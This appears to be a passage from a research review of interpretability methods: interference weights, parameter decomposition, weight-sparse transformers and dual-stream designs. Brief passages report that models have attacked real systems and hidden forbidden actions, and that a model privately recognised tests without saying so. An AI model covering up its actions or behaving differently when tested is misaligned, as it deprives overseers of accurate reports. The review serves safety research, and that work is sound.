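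Sorting was unnecessary for a feature that responds to Chinese text, because its largest weights were already helpful. They pointed to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Sorting was only partly successful for a feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words. It moved down several of the feature's largest weights, which were harmful because they promote Arabic-script tokens, but other harmful weights remained among the most effective ones.

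Another feature is active on newlines within blocks of code declarations. Attention to tokens such as "public" signals that the text is code, but does so about equally for newlines and other whitespace. Strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens, which are among the most effective weights, prevent the feature from activating on anything but a newline. The feature's largest positive inputs come from token positions, but position has little net effect because it also reaches the feature through attention with almost exactly the opposite effect. Looking only at large positive weights would therefore wrongly suggest that the feature tracks position, and would miss the role of the negative weights.

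### How many weights remain

In a sample of 1,111 weights, the ineffective ones had almost no effect on the loss. The moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each of the six tables, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. A filter based on effectiveness should therefore keep the most important connections, though it will also keep some harmful ones.

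The team then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective:

| Weights kept | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.011 |
| 15% | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage. But even 15% of the table is about 50 million weights, 17 times the original model's parameter count. Keeping only 1%, about as many weights as the original has parameters, seriously damaged the model.

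A more accurate score would probably not shrink the table much further. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, though many of these values were close to zero. The most helpful 2.43% of weights accounted for 90% of the sample's positive helpfulness, and the top 13.6% accounted for 99%. In the full table, 2.43% is about 8 million weights, almost three times the original parameter count. This estimate may be optimistic, because it adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together can have a different effect.

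The team stopped training this model while its loss was still falling, and in the toy models interference looked different after longer training. It is unknown whether a better-trained or larger transformer would have the same proportion of harmful weights.

### Whether a different basis would help

A table of weights can be dense in one set of units and sparse in another. Suppose any of 1,000 tokens that end a word can precede any of 1,000 tokens that begin one. Listing every pair requires a million weights. Adding two intermediate units, "a word has ended" and "a word begins", reduces this to 1,000 + 1 + 1,000 = 2,001 weights. Turner and colleagues think their model may factor its tokens in a similar way, for instance by language or part of speech, and that finding better units is more promising than refining the scores. They haven't found such units yet.

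Other researchers propose returning to neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition. He and another researcher found the InceptionV1 circuit that seemed to spread a car feature over dog neurons, and he now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases and estimates that about 90% of the cases examined have one main function.

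Two studies from November 2026 support part of this view. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the stream at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each forward pass of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the loss by only 2.9%. This model uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token.

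More interpretable neurons would remove the need for a transcoder and its errors, but they would not remove interference weights. Neurons in different layers are still connected through a residual stream with fewer dimensions than there are neurons, so the limit on rank still applies. The sparsity that Tigges and colleagues measured also concerns activations in a single forward pass. Different neurons can matter in the next pass, so the result supports short explanations of single prompts but does not show whether the weights that apply to all prompts are sparse.

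### Whether safety work can ignore interference

Olah and colleagues think that whether interference weights can be ignored depends on the purpose of the research. Interference weights may be one cause of adversarial examples, so robustness researchers can't ignore them. Alignment researchers want to know what training has taught the model to do, and for that purpose interference is mostly noise. Olah and colleagues think alignment researchers can probably set interference largely aside, but they are not fully convinced. They also suggest that the possibility of analysing a whole model may depend on whether interference can be set aside.

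The results from the tiny model support ignoring interference on ordinary text, where the harmful weights have limited effects. But every score is an average over the training corpus. The filter that keeps 30% of the weights has a threshold of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token, so a weight passes if its effects add up to 0.07 nats over the sample of 537 million tokens. Although this threshold is low enough to catch many rare effects, a weight whose source never appears in the sample scores zero, even if it would determine the output in some unusual situation. Features that never occur together in training can also have the largest interference weights, and an attacker could deliberately activate them together. A filtered table is therefore least reliable for inputs unlike the training data, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

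### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the change is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but much of the reason is urgency. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Newer models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor by reading their output. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda,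 Engels and colleagues, 2025).

These decisions are evidence that two leading teams don't expect complete explanations soon enough to help with current models. They are much weaker evidence that such explanations are impossible, since a team that expected them in ten years could make the same choice.

One alternative is to translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a residual-stream vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the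 team checked its findings with other methods. Because this approach does not examine the connections between features, it avoids interference weights, but it can indicate only what the stream contains at one position, not which circuit put it there.

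## Decomposing weights and training models with fewer connections

Transcoders replace a model's MLP layers with wider networks, which reproduce the layers' outputs imperfectly and can compute them by different steps. Two other approaches avoid this replacement. One splits the trained model's own weights into simpler parts, and the other trains a new model with so few connections that people can follow them.

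### Splitting the weights into a sum

Listing all of a model's weights in order gives one long vector, θ. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed writing this vector as a sum of others of the same length:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each of these parameter components can have non-zero entries anywhere in the network. For example, a model might store the fact that the sky is blue in several neurons across several layers, and a single component could hold all the weights involved. Deleting that component should not change the output on inputs that do not use the fact.

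Braun and colleagues look for components with three properties:

- *Faithfulness.* The components add up to the original weights. This is stricter than the faithfulness of a circuit, because different weights can produce the same behaviour.
- *Minimality.* The model needs only a few components on any one input.
- *Simplicity.* Each component involves few layers and, within a layer, few directions.

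The pentagon of five features in two dimensions can be decomposed in this way. Its matrix W has one column per feature, so each of five components can hold one column and zeros elsewhere. If only feature 1 is active, the full model's readings are (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31), while the first component alone gives (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). After a bias of −0.31 and the ReLU, both output 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest. On this input, the other four components only add interference that the bias and the ReLU remove.

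The 2025 method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, trains all the components together. For each batch of inputs, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, runs the model with only the highest-scoring ones, and adjusts them so that the result matches the original model's output. Two other loss terms keep the sum of the components close to θ and the active components simple.

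The method recovered one component per feature in a toy model of superposition. It also found the expected components in a network that spreads functions over several layers and in the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Bhagat and colleagues later traced the low loss of the 50-neuron network to leakage between its inputs and outputs. Its true mechanisms are therefore somewhat uncertain, which makes it a weaker test of the method than it seemed.

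Three problems kept the method from being used on larger models. Each component took up as much memory as the whole network, the user had to guess how many components to use for an input, and gradients often predict the effects of ablation poorly.

### Random ablation as the test of importance

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems. They split each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces called subcomponents:

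W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads along one direction, v, and writes along another, u, like a term in a singular value decomposition. But there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, and training shapes them so that few matter on any one input.

A small auxiliary network predicts the causal importance g of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies the subcomponent by

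m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, anything from none to all of it may remain. The masked model has to match the original output, while a penalty pushes g towards 0. The result is a low g only for subcomponents whose removal, partial or complete, does little harm.

Random masks also reveal subcomponents whose effects cancel, which a single ablation would miss. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so neither seems to matter. Random masks usually remove different amounts of each, which changes the logit, so both need a high g.

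Bushnaq and colleagues tested this method only on toy models, including two that the earlier method could barely handle. The method splits a mechanism that spans several matrices into several subcomponents, which researchers then have to group.

### Decomposing a four-layer language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extends the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. The model has four layers, six attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, and was trained on text from the Pile. In addition to random masks, the researchers used an adversarial optimiser, which searches for the masks that do the most damage without masking the important subcomponents. They also penalised subcomponents that matter on many tokens, to encourage simpler ones.

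Training used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, with an average of 205 per token. Those 10,000 contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, which is close to the 28 million weights outside the model's embeddings. By contrast, the table of virtual weights for the tiny one-layer transcoder model was more than 100 times the size of that model. But the list of subcomponents doesn't include the connections between them.

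The table shows how well the parts reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of the original training compute at which the model had reached the same loss:

| Subcomponents kept | Loss (nats) | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks on the unimportant ones | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

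A rise of 0.23 nats undoes most of the benefit of training, so the subcomponents that the method rates unimportant still contribute noticeably together.

The ablation test guards against a failure that affects transcoders. A decomposition could contain a separate component for every training example, each producing the right output for its own example. Random masks would switch on many of these components at once and spoil the output. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all the features available to them.

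The decomposition is only partly robust to adversarially chosen masks. After 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents are therefore essential. The researchers want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because each unused subcomponent adds a little random interference, and a long enough search can find masks that make many of these small contributions add up and change the output.

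### One attention behaviour in several heads

The query weights of a layer's six heads form one 768 × 768 matrix. Each subcomponent of this matrix reads a single direction of the residual stream and produces 768 numbers, 128 for each head, so it can influence all six heads. In the second layer, no query or key subcomponent was confined to one head.

One head in that layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and researchers would normally label it the previous-token head. In the decomposition, this behaviour comes from one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both important on nearly every token. Together they raise the attention score at short distances in several heads. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had strongly attended to them, while ablating any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.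 A circuit diagram with heads as its nodes would show only the strongest of these heads.

The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets and newlines. This pair directs attention to boundaries in the text, a few tokens back in some heads and much further back in another.

Several heads might share a behaviour because each carries different information. To test this, the researchers compared the subspaces that the heads' OV circuits read from and write to, giving more weight to directions along which the data vary. Among previous-token heads, both kinds of subspace overlapped about as much as random ones, with perhaps slightly less overlap for reading and slightly more for writing. This fits the idea that the heads divide the information between them, which would let the layer move more than one head's 128 dimensions can hold. But unrelated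 heads would give similar results, and the researchers call the effects very weak.

Subcomponents still pick up irrelevant signals. One query subcomponent responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it mostly affects the output only if a word such as "it" or "there" came earlier. After "she" or "they", it can be strongly active with no effect on the output. Even when it directs attention to an "it", that word may belong to an unrelated sentence. Parameter decomposition therefore leaves interference in the residual stream and is meant to identify which signals matter on a given token.

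### Six subcomponents or 150

The model completes "The princess lost" with "her" at a probability of 0.586. To find a circuit for this prediction, the researchers kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for the few that it needs. With everything else set to zero, six were enough, and they raised the probability to 0.895. They form two paths:

- From "princess", a signal associated with women passes through two MLP subcomponents and then through attention in the last layer to the position of "lost".
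- From "lost", two MLP subcomponents promote a pronoun.

The circuit looks complete, and it also works for "The lady lost". But when the adversary could switch some of the omitted subcomponents back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents promote the right answer but don't suppress the paths that favour other answers. A search that included the adversary found a circuit of 150 subcomponents, which kept the probability at 0.443 under the same attack. The researchers traced its two main paths and did not try to explain the rest.

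They think this problem affects much of the earlier work on circuits. Any search that removes everything outside the circuit at once can find a set of removals whose errors cancel. The 150 subcomponents are probably a better estimate of how much of the model is involved, although the adversary can make a circuit too large by exploiting interference.

Even the larger circuit describes influence on only one prompt. Its edges come from gradients, which can understate an effect when attention is nearly all on one token. Nobody could use the graph to compute the output without the model. Some subcomponents also have several meanings. The one that carries the "princess" signal responds to women's names and to various unrelated, often scientific, passages.

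To test the method's practical use, the researchers rewrote one subcomponent so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. The researchers had also picked the task because a few subcomponents seemed to be devoted to it.

### Training with most weights at zero

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI described a way to train models that are easier to interpret, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, and in the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also set activations to zero in most parts of the network, leaving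 about one in four non-zero.

Sparse weights change how components share the residual stream. Suppose the stream has 2,000 coordinates, and each neuron reads from five of them and writes to five, all chosen at random. A later neuron then reads from a coordinate that a given earlier neuron writes to about 1% of the time, and in all other cases the virtual weight between them is exactly zero. In a dense model, every neuron reads from and writes to all the coordinates. Sparsity also gives the coordinates a meaning they usually lack, because rotating the stream would fill the weight matrices with non-zero values.

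Gao and colleagues found that in models trained with fewer connections, concepts often remain spread over several nodes that also do other things, especially in harder tasks. Some of the remaining connections may therefore still carry unwanted signals, so *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post about the project, slightly overstates the case when it describes this training as a straightforward way to be sure that no interference weights remain.

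To measure how simple the circuits are, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each task, they trained a mask that keeps as few nodes as possible while holding the loss at 0.15 nats, a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. The nodes are single neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to one coordinate of the stream. They fixed every node outside the circuit at its average value over the training text.

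### A circuit with nine edges

One task is to close a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges, and works as follows:

1. The first MLP layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any opening mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head with a constant query uses the first signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark.
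3. The head copies the second signal, whose sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network. The team therefore hopes researchers can find such circuits from the weights alone, without first choosing a task.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole context, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. If this explanation is right, an extra open bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a simple list twice, while a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close it only once. The unpruned model made both mistakes, which is strong evidence for the explanation because the team derived these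 predictions from the circuit.

At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. But the team explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The bracket circuit has six channels with 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified account leaves out 59 other components with another 1,217 connections.

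The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making a sparse model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both its ability and its circuits, but Gao and colleagues could not yet keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect this kind of model ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

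### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. Four further tests suggested that they did not show what the model was doing:

- *A nonsense task.* The search had to find a circuit that follows a sentence about a boy with "is" and one about a girl with "when". It succeeded with about 30 nodes and more than 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10.
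- *Missing attention.* In the full model, a head attends strongly to the name. In the circuit, the same head attends equally to every token and still works, because the nodes it copies from respond almost only to names.
- *Changed roles.* One node responds to male names in the full model and to female names in the circuit.
- *Wrong generalisation.* In "when Leo went to the shop, Mia urged", the model has to predict "him". The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the 77 successful searches found this rule, which fails when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those sentences.

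The final normalisation step partly explains this, because it enlarges whatever is left after an ablation, which lets a few small contributions produce a confident answer. When Drori froze the normalisation factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. Freezing them improved generalisation in one model but worsened it in a narrower one.

These results do not transfer directly to the OpenAI circuits, because Drori replaced removed nodes with zero and Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though they would have added around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. One commenter on the post had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits, but called the evidence of changed roles "very crisp". Another, who works on parameter decomposition, had seen the same problem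 there and recommended using an adversary to choose which of the omitted nodes to remove. The adversary has to make one choice for a whole batch so that it can't exploit noise in single inputs.

Drori attributes the problem to the search and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile. The comparison of circuit sizes is now less certain, because nobody has repeated it with a search that requires faithfulness. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger because predictions based on it held in the full model. Gao and colleagues had also acknowledged that replacing nodes with averages is an imperfect test, although removing their circuits severely damaged performance.

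### Dividing the residual stream

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) restricts where components can write by keeping two running totals at each position. Attention layers add only to the token stream, which starts as the embedding, and MLP layers add only to the context stream, which starts at zero. The model also divides the 516 dimensions into six channels, one per head, and limits how information moves between them. In the strictest version, information moves between channels only through the attention patterns. In the version Kerce and Fox recommend, each attention matrix that mixes channels has one number for every pair of heads, or 36 in total, compared with about 266,000 for an ordinary matrix of that size.

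| Exchange between channels | Loss (nats) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 2.42 | – |
| One number per pair of heads in attention, unrestricted in MLP layers | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| None in attention, unrestricted in MLP layers | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| None in either | 2.62 | 8% |

All four models already have two streams, so these figures leave out the effect of the split itself. In separate, shorter runs, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67. The recommended version's loss is therefore probably about 6% higher than an ordinary transformer's.

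The evidence that the design is easier to interpret is weak. The best evidence comes from a test of which heads link a pronoun to the right noun. With no exchange between channels in attention, one head attended most strongly to the right noun in 48% of cases, while in the unrestricted model several heads each did so in 25 to 30% of cases. Removing the token stream also raised the loss by 36%, compared with 9.5% for the context stream. But the token stream contains the embedding, so this difference would be expected whether or not the split made the model easier to interpret.

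Kerce and Fox also sharpened the attention patterns until most heads selected a single token. The loss rose by 16% in the recommended version, which they take as a sign of discrete algorithms. But it rose by only 20% in the unrestricted model, so the test barely distinguishes the two. They did not trace any circuits. The models have fewer than 30 million parameters and were trained on primary-school teaching material, which probably makes clear structure easier to learn than ordinary web text does.

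The division does not end interference either, because MLP layers, queries and keys read the sum of the two streams, where information from both still overlaps. Queries and keys also read across all the channels, even in the strictest version.

### Transcoders with few connections

Researchers can also limit the connections between learned features without changing the original model. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, an early-stage project that Drori described in 2025, trains a switch for each virtual weight between features. Each switch has one setting, on or off, for all inputs, and the loss penalises every switch that is on. Training should therefore remove interference weights but keep useful negative weights, which methods that rely on features being active together can miss.

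The results for Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, are preliminary. Reconstruction improved as the number of connections grew, and many connections made sense, but most features never became active. One feature that responds to capitalised words after "of" had 169 inputs, and most of these seemed to detect "of" in different contexts, which is harder to understand than a single "of" feature would have been. The method also uses the original model's attention patterns, so it cannot explain where heads attend.

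### What carries over to a dense model

Parameter decomposition gives the most direct evidence about ordinary models, because its parts add up to the model's actual weights. That evidence comes from only one small model so far, and it suggests that even a simple pronoun prediction can involve well over a hundred parts. Sparsely connected transcoders also start from an ordinary model, but their features can differ from the model's mechanisms in the same ways that other transcoders' features can.

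A weight-sparse model has much less interference than a dense one, but it is a different network, so its circuits may have no counterpart in the dense model. Gao and colleagues tried to link the two by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of a dense model and back at every layer. The training objective includes how well the two models work together when a run switches from one to the other partway through.

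The team worked out a change to the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, used a bridge to translate it, and added the result to the activations of a four-layer dense model. The dense model's probability of a single mark rose steeply, although the string had opened with a double one. A similar change to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that the dense model has a usable version of each signal, but not that it computes the signal through the same few connections, since the bridges match activations and outputs without comparing weights.

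The Dual-Stream Transformer has no such link to an existing model. Its heads were more specialised than those of the unrestricted version, which suggests that the constraint creates some of this specialisation. Finding a specialised head in this model would therefore be weak evidence that an ordinary transformer has one too.

Gao and colleagues and the Goodfire team both propose to save compute by explaining a model on only some inputs. A bridged sparse model could cover a narrow set, such as inputs that involve deception or refusal, and a parameter decomposition could keep only the subcomponents that matter for a chosen set. Neither team has yet tried this on a large model.
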